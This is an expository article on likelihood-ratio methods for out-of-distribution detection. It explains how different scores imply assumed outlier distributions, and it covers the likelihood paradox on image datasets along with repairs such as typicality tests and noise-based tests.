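# Likelihood ratios for out-of-distribution detection and the outlier distributions they assume

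## How a likelihood ratio flags unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input comes from the same source as a machine-learning system's training data. It matters because a trained network gives some answer to every input, even one unlike anything in that data. A network that labels the parts of a street scene as road, sky or bicycle will also give one of those labels to a mattress in the road, often with high confidence. Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified novel inputs as an important potential source of error. At the time, the difficulty of showing that a network would stay reliable in routine use was holding back industrial applications.

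In-distribution data come from p_in, the distribution that produced the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or outliers, come from some other distribution, p_out. The designer of a detector has samples from p_in but usually knows nothing definite about p_out. Near outliers differ from the training data only in content, while far outliers also differ in style and domain. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the distinction with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ships and cats. Photographs from CIFAR-100, a related collection with other classes, are near outliers, and the house numbers in the SVHN dataset are far outliers.

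A detector gives each input a number, its score, and flags the input as OOD when the score falls below a threshold. The obvious score is the likelihood, meaning the probability or density that a model of the training data assigns to the input. A likelihood-ratio score brings in a second distribution:

S(x) = log p_in(x) − log p_proxy(x)

Here the OOD proxy, p_proxy, replaces the unknown p_out. The score is low when the proxy assigns the input much more probability than the model of the training data does. Many papers invert the ratio so that high values mean OOD, and reversing the sign of the score converts between the two forms.

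### Models that assign probabilities to inputs

Both scores require a model that can assign a probability to an input as large as a photograph or a paragraph. Four families of such models are common.

An autoregressive model treats the input as a sequence and predicts each element from the ones before it. The probability of the whole is the product of the predictions, so the log-likelihood is a sum:

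log p(x) = log p(x_1) + log p(x_2 | x_1) + … + log p(x_T | x_1, …, x_{T−1})

PixelCNN++ computes the log-likelihood of an image by summing the log-probability of each pixel given the pixels before it. A language model does the same with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers train language models by minimising the negative of this sum, so standard software already computes the likelihood. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) takes advantage of this.

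A normalizing flow, such as Glow, is an invertible function f that turns data into simple random noise, usually Gaussian. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) describes this mapping as conserving probability mass. If f stretches the space around x, the density there must change by the same factor, which gives the exact formula p(x) = p_noise(f(x)) · |det J(x)|, where J is the matrix of derivatives of f.

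A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates an input from hidden variables z. Its likelihood is an average over every possible value of z, which is too expensive to compute, so practitioners work with a lower bound, the ELBO:

log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term measures how well hidden values inferred from x reproduce x. The second penalizes those values by how far they stray from the model's prior distribution over z. The difference between two lower bounds on log-likelihoods does not bound the true difference, so a likelihood ratio estimated from two VAEs can be too high or too low.

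A diffusion model learns to reverse the gradual addition of noise, and its training objective gives a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) computes the likelihood itself, up to numerical error, by replacing the random denoising process with a deterministic one and tracking how the density changes along its path. Detectors built on VAEs and diffusion models often don't use likelihood. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) classifies both as methods that score an input by its distance from the model's reconstruction of it.

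Image researchers usually report likelihoods in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood, divided by the number of values in the input. A lower figure means a more probable input. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, or 3,072 values, so a difference of only 0.1 bits per dimension between two images adds up to 307 bits, which makes one image more than 10^92 times as probable as the other.

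### How researchers measure a detector

In the usual experiment, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, researchers train a model on one dataset, use a second dataset from another source as the outliers, and score held-out examples from both. The second dataset determines p_out for that experiment. The result therefore measures how well the detector identifies those particular outliers, and the same detector can do well on one set and badly on another.

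The standard summary of detection performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged at every threshold. The area is the chance that a random in-distribution input scores as more in-distribution than a random outlier, with ties counting half. A value of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A value well below 0.5 means the score separates the two groups but ranks them in the wrong order.

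AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to a score leaves its AUROC unchanged. Two scores with very different formulas can therefore be equivalent as detectors. Bitterwolf and colleagues also prove the converse, that if two scores have equal AUROC for every possible pair of distributions, one must be a strictly increasing function of the other.

FPR95 is the share of negatives that a detector wrongly accepts as positives when its threshold catches 95% of the positives. Papers differ on which class is positive, and this choice can change the result. Suppose in-distribution data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, outliers come from one with the same mean and standard deviation 0.1, and a detector flags values close to zero. FPR95 is 16% if outliers are the positive class and 53% if in-distribution data are.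 AUROC is the same under either convention.

### Two hypotheses and the best test

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, credit Bishop with treating detection as a choice between two distributions. The null hypothesis is that x came from p_in, and the alternative is that x came from p_out. Lin and Gu (2023), in *FLatS*, swap the two names, which does not alter the argument. A detector can raise a false alarm on an in-distribution input or miss an outlier, and moving the threshold makes one error less likely and the other more likely.

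If the designer knows both densities exactly, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, published in 1933, shows which detector to use. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Neyman-Pearson lemma* states that the likelihood-ratio test is a most powerful test among all tests with the same significance level. Here, the significance level is the false-alarm rate and the power is the share of outliers caught. So for a given false-alarm rate, no detector can catch more outliers than one that flags x whenever p_out(x)/p_in(x) exceeds a suitable constant k.

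An exchange argument shows why. Let A be the region where the ratio exceeds k, and let B be any other region with the same false-alarm rate. Outside their overlap, A and B contain the same share, m, of the in-distribution data. In A's part, p_out is more than k times p_in, so that part catches at least km of the outliers. In B's part, p_out is at most k times p_in, so that part catches at most km. Replacing A with B therefore cannot increase the detection rate. The ratio ranks points by how much they add to the detection rate relative to how much they add to the false-alarm rate.

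This holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ROC curve for the likelihood ratio lies on or above the curve for any other score, and the area under it, the AUROC, is the largest possible. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, add that the likelihood ratio is the best score whether the designer caps one error rate or assigns a penalty to each kind of error, and that only the threshold differs.

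The ratio also has an advantage over a density alone because it does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Järve and colleagues show that simply stretching the axis can reverse which of two points has the higher density. A change of coordinates multiplies p_in and p_out by the same factor at each point, so the factor cancels in the ratio.

A Bayesian reaches the same score by another route. Let α be the share of outliers among the inputs that the system will meet, and write r(x) for p_out(x)/p_in(x). Bayes' rule gives the probability that x is an outlier:

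P(outlier | x) = α p_out(x) / [α p_out(x) + (1 − α) p_in(x)] = 1 / [1 + (1 − α)/(α r(x))]

The posterior strictly increases with r(x), because the fraction in the last denominator shrinks as r(x) grows. It therefore gives the same ranking and the same AUROC as the ratio, whatever the value of α.

α does matter when deciding what to do about a particular input. If an input is ten times as probable under p_out as under p_in, and half of all inputs are outliers, the chance that this one is an outlier is 91%. If only one input in a hundred is an outlier, the chance is 9%. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Hölle, Kellermann and Belagiannis, 2025), which covers detecting unknown objects in driving scenes, accounts for the prior odds in the threshold.

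None of these formulas involves the system's task. Paplhám and colleagues stress that the best score for OOD detection does not depend on the loss of the prediction task. A classifier may label an outlier correctly and misclassify an in-distribution input. The ratio is evidence only about where an input came from, which is related to Bishop's original worry about reliability but narrower.

### The OOD proxy

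The lemma requires p_out, which nobody has in practice. Zhang and Wischik respond with the OOD proxy framework. They observe that several published detectors, originally presented as repairs to likelihood, all reduce to a ratio between p_in and a second distribution that serves as a proxy for p_out. Depending on the detector, the proxy may be a model of corrupted training data, the distribution implied by a file compressor, a model of images in general, or a model restricted to small patches of the image. Plain likelihood also fits the framework, with the constant proxy that Bishop suggested.

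On this view, a proxy represents what the designer expects outliers to look like. Zhang and colleagues describe it as carrying a human's subjective understanding of the OOD distribution. Someone who flags inputs because they compress well is making an assumption about outliers, even if unintentionally, and the framework makes that assumption explicit enough to compare with the outliers that actually appear.

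Zhang and Wischik also use the proxy to define what a detector is sensitive to. Researchers often say that a detector should respond to the semantics of an image, its meaningful content, and ignore incidental features such as background. Zhang and Wischik find semantics hard to define rigorously and propose defining the semantics of p_in as the features absent from the proxy. Features common to both distributions tend to cancel in the ratio. This definition shifts the difficulty to choosing a proxy, and Zhang and Wischik leave open how to find one that works against many different sets of outliers.

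The lemma's guarantee covers the ratio computed with the true p_out. A ratio computed with a proxy has this guarantee only to the extent that the proxy ranks inputs as p_out would. Hölle and colleagues create proxy outliers by cutting objects out of other photographs and pasting them into street scenes. They warn that the features of these pasted objects only approximate those of real unknown objects and may introduce bias.

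### Reading a proxy off a score

The framework also works in reverse. Given any score s, with low values meaning OOD, one can ask which proxy would make s a likelihood-ratio score. Setting s(x) equal to log p_in(x) − log p_proxy(x), up to a constant, and solving for the proxy gives

p_proxy(x) = p_in(x) exp(−s(x)) / Z, where Z = E_in[exp(−s(x))]

The constant Z makes the proxy integrate to one. It is the average of exp(−s) over in-distribution data, so the construction works only if that average is finite. Substituting the proxy into the log-likelihood ratio gives s(x) + log Z, which is the original score plus a constant that only shifts the threshold.

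Zhang and Wischik apply the idea to a detector that contains no density model. Some methods flag inputs for which an ordinary classifier's predicted class probabilities have high entropy H, meaning that the classifier spreads its probability over many classes. The score is s = −H, so the implied proxy distribution is proportional to exp(H(x)) p_in(x). Zhang and Wischik say it would be interesting to speculate about what this distribution looks like, and they know of no work on the question.

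With K classes, entropy lies between 0 and log K, so exp(H) lies between 1 and K. Z is therefore finite, and the proxy's density can nowhere exceed K times that of the training distribution. For a ten-class problem, the implied outliers are in-distribution inputs, reweighted by a factor of at most ten towards those with ambiguous labels. A house number shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles fits this description poorly. An entropy detector may still catch the house number because of how the classifier happens to behave far from its training data, but the likelihood-ratio argument gives no reason to expect this.

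Doubling a score s leaves its ranking of inputs intact but changes exp(−s), and so changes the proxy distribution. A ranking therefore corresponds to a family of proxies, and the score's scale determines which one the recipe returns.

### A worked example in one dimension

An example with one number per input shows how much detection depends on the proxy. Suppose in-distribution data follow N(0, 1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outlier distribution is also centred on 0, but is either narrow, with standard deviation 0.1, or wide, with standard deviation 3. The designer has to choose a proxy without knowing which kind of outlier will arrive.

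For a normal proxy with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the score is

S(x) = log τ + (x²/2)(1/τ² − 1)

With the narrow proxy, τ = 0.1, this becomes S(x) = −2.30 + 49.5x². The score rises with distance from zero, so the detector flags values near zero. With the wide proxy, τ = 3, it becomes S(x) = 1.10 − 0.44x², so the detector flags values far from zero and ranks all inputs in the opposite order.

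Their AUROC values follow from one probability, the chance that an outlier lies further from zero than an in-distribution input. Write the in-distribution input as Z_1 and the outlier as σZ_2, where Z_1 and Z_2 are independent draws from N(0, 1) and σ is the true standard deviation of the outliers. The outlier lies further out when |Z_1|/|Z_2| is less than σ. Plotted on a plane, the point (|Z_2|, |Z_1|) is equally likely to lie in any direction between 0 and 90 degrees, because the joint distribution of Z_1 and Z_2 looks the same from every angle. The ratio |Z_1|/|Z_2| is the tangent of that direction. The probability is therefore the share of the quarter-turn whose tangent is below σ:

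P(|X_out| > |X_in|) = (2/π) arctan(σ)

This probability is 0.063 for σ = 0.1 and 0.795 for σ = 3. The wide proxy ranks an outlier correctly when the outlier is further out than the inlier, so these are its AUROC values. The narrow proxy ranks correctly in the opposite case, so its AUROC values are 0.937 and 0.205.

| Proxy | AUROC on narrow outliers | AUROC on wide outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow (standard deviation 0.1) | 0.937 | 0.205 |
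| Wide (standard deviation 3) | 0.063 | 0.795 |

Both detectors use the correct p_in, so their failures don't come from a badly fitted model. Each is the best possible detector for the outliers it assumes and far worse than guessing for the other kind. If the narrow-proxy detector flags every input that has a higher density under the proxy than under p_in, it catches 97% of narrow outliers and 6% of wide ones, and wrongly flags 17% of in-distribution inputs.

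The narrow case is the surprising one, because the outliers sit where in-distribution data are densest. In Lin and Gu's example, which uses the same pair of distributions, 0 has the highest density under p_in, yet its density under the narrow p_out is ten times as high. At 1, the ratio of p_out to p_in is 10 · exp(−49.5), which is almost zero. Zhang and Wischik distinguish asking whether a value is rare under p_in, which is reasonable, from asking whether it came from another distribution, which p_in alone cannot settle.

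However, a proxy can be useful without being accurate. Any τ above 1 gives the same ranking as τ = 3, so a proxy with standard deviation 50 works as well as the true distribution for outliers with standard deviation 3. Likewise, any τ below 1 gives the same ranking as τ = 0.1. In this example, the designer only has to judge correctly whether outliers are more or less spread out than the training data.

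The example also shows why the proviso about normalising matters. For the score s(x) = −ax², with a positive, the recipe gives a proxy proportional to exp(−(1 − 2a)x²/2). If a is less than 1/2, this is a normal distribution with variance 1/(1 − 2a), and a = 4/9 gives the wide proxy again. At a = 1/2 the proxy is flat along an infinite line, and for larger a it grows without limit, so in neither case can it be normalised into a probability distribution. All these scores rank inputs identically, so when the recipe fails to give a distribution, shrinking the scale of the score can sometimes produce one without changing the ranking.

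### Proxies that contain in-distribution data

A proxy built from a large general collection, such as images or text from the internet, often includes material resembling the training data. A lemma of Bitterwolf and colleagues shows that this overlap does not harm the ranking when the densities are exact, even though it raises the proxy's density on inputs the detector should accept.

Let p_o be a distribution of outliers that is positive everywhere, and let λ be any positive number. The lemma is that the two scores

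p_in(x)/p_o(x) and p_in(x)/[p_in(x) + λp_o(x)]

always rank inputs in the same order. To see this, write t for the first score. Dividing the top and bottom of the second by p_o(x) turns it into t/(t + λ), which increases strictly with t. Apart from a constant factor of 1 + λ, the denominator of the second score is a mixture of in-distribution data and outliers in the proportions 1 to λ. At λ = 1 half of the proxy is in-distribution data, and at λ = 1/9 nine-tenths of it is. The AUROC is the same in each case as with a pure proxy.

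The same expression is the posterior probability that x is in-distribution when λ is the ratio of outliers to in-distribution inputs. Bitterwolf and colleagues use this interpretation to show that an optimal classifier trained to tell the two groups apart would rank inputs exactly as the density ratio does.

Contamination does change the spread of the scores. Against a mixed proxy the ratio can never exceed 1 + λ, so all strongly in-distribution inputs score just below that limit. In the one-dimensional example, mixing the narrow proxy half and half with in-distribution data still leaves 1 ranked below 3, but both ratios are so close to 2 that double precision stores them as the same number. With nine-tenths contamination the log-ratio cannot rise above 0.105. Modelling errors that would hardly matter against a pure proxy can then reorder many inputs, so a designer with imperfect models still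 has reason to remove in-distribution material from the proxy's training data.

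## Likelihood alone, which assumes outliers are spread uniformly

The simplest detector flags an input when a model of the training data gives it a low likelihood. This appears to need no assumption about outliers, but Bishop made the assumption explicit in 1994 by modelling novel data with a constant density. Zhang and Wischik read the constant as expressing the idea that outliers spread widely over a large area. If p_proxy(x) = c throughout a bounded region, the likelihood-ratio score is

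S(x) = log p_in(x) − log c

The second term is the same for every input, so it only shifts the threshold. Thresholding the likelihood is therefore a likelihood-ratio test against uniformly spread outliers.

For images, this is an odd assumption about outliers. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 whole numbers between 0 and 255. The uniform proxy gives every possible image the same probability, equivalent to 8 bits per dimension, and an image drawn from it looks like television static. If the model of the training data gives an image b bits per dimension, the score in bits is 3,072 × (8 − b). An image at 4 bits per dimension scores 12,288 and one at 3 bits scores 15,360. Both are far more probable under the model than under the proxy, so a detector that flagged only inputs more probable under the proxy would accept practically any photograph. In practice the designer sets a much higher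 threshold, and the detector then separates photographs by how much more probable each one is under the model than under the proxy.

Bitterwolf and colleagues make the same point in terms of classifiers. Their Lemma 3 applies an earlier lemma to the case where the outliers are uniform noise. For inputs whose values lie between 0 and 1, the uniform density equals 1, so density ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier trained to tell real data from that noise would. They conclude that density is a poor score for complex images, because there is little reason to expect a classifier trained to tell certain classes of photograph from noise to give useful scores to photographs of other classes.

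The lemma concerns an ideal classifier. For the two images above, with equal amounts of noise and data, that classifier's probabilities of "noise" are about 2^−12,288 and 2^−15,360. No ordinary training procedure could teach a network to distinguish such small probabilities, so a trained classifier could not reproduce the ranking.

### Models that prefer house numbers

The best-known evidence against likelihood comes from *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2019), by Eric Nalisnick and colleagues. They trained three kinds of model, the flow Glow, the autoregressive PixelCNN and a VAE, and compared the likelihoods of held-out images from the training dataset with those of images from another dataset. Glow trained on CIFAR-10 gave higher likelihoods to SVHN house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. In a follow-up, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models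 Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found the same reversal in all three kinds of model when trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on the handwritten digits of MNIST.

Later experiments reproduced the failure with newer models. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) tested a flow and a diffusion model. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) used ResFlow, a flow built from residual networks. *The Signal in the Noise* used a continuous flow, which transforms data by following a differential equation. The table gives the AUROC of plain likelihood for each model. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

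| Model | Trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN outliers | Trained on CIFAR-10, CelebA outliers | Trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion model (Kamkari and colleagues) | 0.064 | 0.360 | 0.996 |
| ResFlow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.026 | 0.635 | 0.997 |
| Continuous flow (*The Signal in the Noise*) | 0.105 | 0.496 | 0.980 |

An AUROC of 0.063 means that the flow assigns a higher likelihood to a random SVHN house number than to a random CIFAR-10 photograph about 94% of the time. With the datasets swapped, a flow trained on SVHN detects CIFAR-10 outliers almost perfectly, so an evaluation that trained only on SVHN would have made likelihood look excellent.

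Under the uniform proxy, likelihood should catch the outliers that resemble static. The experiments in *The Signal in the Noise* with artificially damaged CIFAR-10 images fit that prediction closely. Likelihood reached an AUROC of 1.00 on four kinds of added pixel noise, but only 0.20 on images with Gaussian blur and 0.19 on images with altered contrast.

The pattern extends beyond images. In *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, Bomatter and Gouk (2026) trained a continuous flow on electroencephalograms, which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They made outliers by filtering out the faster oscillations. Removing more of these oscillations made the recordings more probable under the model, and AUROC fell from 0.461 with a cutoff at 45 hertz to 0.246 at 30 hertz and 0.016 at 15 hertz. But when they changed the reference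 electrode, against which the others measure voltage, likelihood detected the change with an AUROC of at least 0.927.

### High density where there are almost no data

The models in these experiments almost never generate the outliers to which they assign such high densities. Nalisnick and colleagues note that samples from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers. Their FashionMNIST model assigned an all-black image the highest density of any input they tried, but it never generated such an image.

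A normal distribution in many dimensions behaves the same way. If each of d coordinates is an independent draw from N(0, 1), the squared distance from the centre averages d, and its relative variation shrinks as d grows. With d = 3,072, almost every sample lies between 53 and 58 units from the centre. The density is still highest at the centre, where it is about e^1,536, or 10^667, times the density at a typical sample. Samples almost never fall near the centre because the region around it has so little volume.

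This concentration also explains why the detector can fail so completely. In the earlier one-dimensional example, if outliers have a standard deviation of 0.9, slightly smaller than that of the training data, likelihood has an AUROC of 0.47, close to guessing. If all 3,072 coordinates have that smaller spread, the small differences add up. The squared distances concentrate around 2,488 for outliers and 3,072 for in-distribution data, so the two groups hardly overlap. Outliers then nearly always get higher likelihoods than in-distribution data, and the AUROC drops to a few parts in a billion.

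### The part that entropy plays

Anthony Caterini and Gabriel Loaiza-Ganem, in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2022), expressed the effect as an identity, which Kim and Yoon take as their starting point. Write P for the in-distribution data, Q for the outliers and p_θ for the trained model. The entropy H(P) is the average of −log P(x) over P, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P ‖ p_θ) is the average of log P(x) − log p_θ(x) over P. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Rearranging these definitions gives

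E_P[log p_θ] = −H(P) − KL(P ‖ p_θ)

The same holds for Q, and subtracting one equation from the other gives the average advantage of in-distribution inputs:

E_P[log p_θ] − E_Q[log p_θ] = KL(Q ‖ p_θ) − KL(P ‖ p_θ) + H(Q) − H(P)

With a perfect model, the second term vanishes. The first term helps detection, but a large enough entropy difference can outweigh it. For the narrow outliers in the one-dimensional example, the divergence contributes 1.81 and the entropy difference −2.30, so the outliers' average log-likelihood is about half a unit higher. For the wide outliers, the divergence and the entropy difference are both positive, at 2.90 and 1.10.

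The entropy terms come from the uniform proxy. On a region of volume 1, H(P) equals −KL(P ‖ U), where U is the uniform distribution. The difference H(Q) − H(P) is therefore KL(P ‖ U) − KL(Q ‖ U), which is negative whenever the outliers are further from uniform than the training data. If the true outlier distribution replaces the uniform proxy and the densities are exact, the average advantage becomes KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P), which cannot be negative.

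Kim and Yoon tested the role of entropy by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN outliers, which raises their entropy, and then scoring them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. AUROC rose from near 0 to almost 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01, which is faint if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

A working detector can't add noise only to outliers, since it hasn't yet identified them. Kim and Yoon's method, SPEM, instead adds more noise to inputs that are less similar to the training data, measuring similarity with a ResNet-152 image network pretrained on ImageNet. It raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.026 to 0.992. However, similarity alone scores 0.995, and giving the flow only the noise, without the image, scores 0.994. On this pair the pretrained network distinguishes the outliers, and the flow only measures how much noise SPEM added. Kim and Yoon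 do not claim that SPEM beats similarity alone on these benchmarks. When they replaced the similarities with random numbers of only moderate accuracy, SPEM raised AUROC from 0.76 to 0.82 for a model trained on SVHN with CIFAR-10 outliers, but plain likelihood already reaches 0.997 on that pair.

### Density, volume and mass

Kamkari and colleagues object that explanations based on entropy or concentration assume that the two kinds of image overlap. They find it very plausible that no image belongs to both CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A perfect model of CIFAR-10 would then give SVHN's house numbers essentially no density, and KL(Q ‖ p_θ) would be infinite, which would outweigh any difference in entropy. These explanations therefore leave open why trained models give house numbers a high density at all.

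Their answer is that a model can place a very high density on a region while giving it almost no probability, provided the region is thin enough. They illustrate it with a three-dimensional model made of two distant normal components. The in-distribution component has nearly all the weight and is shaped like a pancake, with standard deviation σ in two directions and a tiny ε in the third. The other component has weight δ and is shaped like a needle, with standard deviation σ in one direction and ε in two. At their centres, the needle's density divided by the pancake's is approximately

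δσ/ε

The needle is therefore denser whenever ε is smaller than δσ. With σ = 1, δ = 10^−6 and ε = 10^−7, its density is ten times as high, although only one sample in a million comes from it.

Training does little to remove such a needle. Placing a share δ of the probability there multiplies the density at the training data by 1 − δ, which raises the average loss by about δ. In the example, the increase is a millionth of a unit per training input. The geometry explains how a dense needle can exist, and the models' reliance on low-level features, discussed later, helps explain why it lies where the house numbers are.

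The account also fits the direction of the failure. Simple images vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so they occupy a thinner region. Kamkari and colleagues measure this with the local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which the model's distribution extends around an input. For a flow, they compute it by counting the directions in which the mapping from noise to images stretches by more than a small threshold. Their detector accepts an input only if both its likelihood and local dimension are high.

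With the same flow, this raised the AUROC from 0.063 to 0.936 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, and from 0.391 to 0.655 for CIFAR-10 against CelebA. It stayed at 0.987 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best pair of thresholds at each false-positive rate, and finding that pair requires labelled outliers. The method also needs the full matrix of derivatives, which *The Signal in the Noise* says takes too much computation to be practical for modern continuous flows.

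Researchers disagree about how much poor fitting is to blame for these failures. Lily Zhang, Mark Goldstein and Rajesh Ranganath argued in 2021 that errors in estimating the density cause them. Kamkari and colleagues responded with an experiment that rules out such errors by treating the model's own samples as the in-distribution data, for which its density is correct by definition. A flow trained on FashionMNIST still gave its own samples lower likelihoods than it gave MNIST digits. The flow's high density on digits may well be an error if the target is images of clothing, but likelihood would also fail if the true distribution had that same density.

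### "Uniform" depends on the coordinates

In *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (2021), Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh blame the use of density itself. As Kamkari and colleagues summarise their argument, likelihood rankings change when someone describes the same data in different coordinates.

Suppose y = g(x), where g is smooth and invertible. The rule that gives a flow its density then relates the two versions:

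log p_Y(y) = log p_X(x) − log |det J_g(x)|

Here J_g is the matrix of derivatives of g. The last term varies from point to point, so it can reverse how two inputs rank by likelihood. It cancels in a likelihood ratio, as the previous section showed.

A suitable change of coordinates can reverse the whole ranking. Take in-distribution data from N(0, 1) and let y be the integral of exp(−t²) from 0 to x. The slope of this function is exp(−x²), so the density in the new coordinate is

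p_Y(y) = exp(−x²/2)/√(2π) ÷ exp(−x²) = exp(x²/2)/√(2π)

The density now rises with distance from zero. As a result, likelihood's AUROC on the wide outliers of the earlier example falls from 0.795 to 0.205 in the new coordinate, even though the data and the quality of the model have not changed.

Changing the coordinate also changes the proxy, though. The new coordinate runs over a bounded interval, and a uniform distribution on that interval corresponds to a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.71 in the original coordinate. This proxy is narrower than the training data, so the detector assumes that outliers are more tightly concentrated than the training data. Anyone who thresholds a density therefore chooses a proxy by choosing the coordinates.

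In some coordinates, likelihood contains no information at all. If we replace a number x with the share of in-distribution data below it, the new variable has the same in-distribution density everywhere. Every input then has the same likelihood, so the AUROC is 0.5. The likelihood ratio still works, because in these coordinates it depends only on the density of the outliers.

Coordinate dependence cannot fully explain the failures on images. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to whole-number pixel values, and relabelling a finite set of images does not change their probabilities. Yet the model assigns higher probabilities to digits than to clothing. The uniform proxy over all possible pixel settings is well defined here, but it describes digits badly.

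### Typicality as a repair

If high likelihood can be as suspicious as low likelihood, a detector could flag both. Nalisnick and colleagues base such a test on the typical set, the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the entropy. For a batch of M inputs, they compute

|(1/M) Σ −log p_θ(x_m) − H|

and flag the batch when the result exceeds a threshold. They estimate H as the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of M held-out in-distribution inputs and choose a value that 99% of those batches stay below.

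The test corrects the original failure if the batch is large enough. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of SVHN batches of two images and all SVHN batches of ten, while wrongly flagging about 1% of CIFAR-10 batches. But the inputs in a batch must all come from the same source, which isn't guaranteed when a system receives mixed inputs one at a time.

For a single input, the test reduces to a likelihood threshold on each side, and the recipe from the previous section for recovering a proxy from a score applies. Taking the score to be s(x) = −|−log p_in(x) − H|, the implied proxy is proportional to

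- e^(−H), a constant, where p_in(x) is below e^(−H)
- e^H · p_in(x)², where p_in(x) is above e^(−H)

The typicality test therefore still uses the uniform proxy for inputs with unusually low likelihood. For inputs with unusually high likelihood, it uses a copy of the training distribution sharpened around its peaks. It assumes that outliers are close to either static or the most probable images.

Outliers with ordinary likelihoods fit neither description. Glow trained on CelebA gave CIFAR-10 images almost the same range of likelihoods as CelebA images, and Nalisnick and colleagues found that no threshold could reliably separate the two. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 pictures from NotMNIST, a set of letters in various typefaces. With a model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each batch held 150 images.

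The typicality test works less well on single images than on batches. In *The Signal in the Noise*, it scored 0.790 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.421 against CelebA. Some CIFAR-10 images, such as those of objects on plain backgrounds, have extreme likelihoods, while the CelebA portraits have likelihoods closer to the average. The test therefore ranked many CIFAR-10 images as less typical than the portraits.

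Typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates. In coordinates that make the in-distribution density constant, every input has exactly the average likelihood, so the test cannot flag any input.

### Testing the noise

A flow provides more information about an image than its likelihood. It turns each image into an array of noise values. If the image is in-distribution and the model is accurate, those values should look like independent draws from N(0, 1). The density of the noise depends only on the sum of the squared values, so a checkerboard of +1s and −1s has the same density as an average noise sample, even though its values are clearly not independent draws from N(0, 1).

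SITN, the method in *The Signal in the Noise*, checks for such patterns. It treats the 3,072 noise values from one image as a sample and uses the Anderson–Darling test to compare their distribution with the normal curve. It also measures how unevenly their energy is spread over frequencies, since correlated values produce dominant frequencies. An image receives a high OOD score if either measurement is extreme compared with those of held-out in-distribution images. Calibrating on those images is enough to control the false alarm rate.

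| Trained on | Outliers | Likelihood | Typicality | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |

Across 19 kinds of damage to CIFAR-10 images, the average AUROC was 0.85 for SITN, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. SITN's characteristic error is to flag some in-distribution images with large patches of plain background, because the flow fails to turn those patches into proper noise. SITN assumes that outliers leave visible structure in the noise, but whether they do depends on the network as well as the data.

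Bomatter and Gouk found a larger advantage for SITN on brain recordings. When they resampled the signals from 100 to 125 hertz, which makes them look slightly smoother to the model, SITN had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.559 for typicality and 0.369 for likelihood. The accuracy of a classifier that labels recordings as normal or abnormal fell from 80.5% on ordinary recordings to 67.5% on an equal mixture of these and copies resampled to 200 hertz. Rejecting the inputs that SITN flagged brought accuracy back to 80.7%, but the classifier then answered about half of the cases.

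### Likelihood on learned features

Järve and colleagues defend likelihood by proving that it gives the highest possible AUROC when outliers are uniform. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma. Likelihood is optimal if the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) always falls as p_in(x) rises, and a constant p_out satisfies this. They also show that optimality requires p_out to have the same value at all points where p_in has the same value. Outliers don't have to be uniform for likelihood to be optimal, as the wide normal outliers in the earlier example show.

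They suggest that some change of coordinates may always make the outliers uniform, and leave the question to future work. In one dimension, replacing each value with the share of outliers below it does this. But it requires knowing the distribution of the outliers, which is the original problem.

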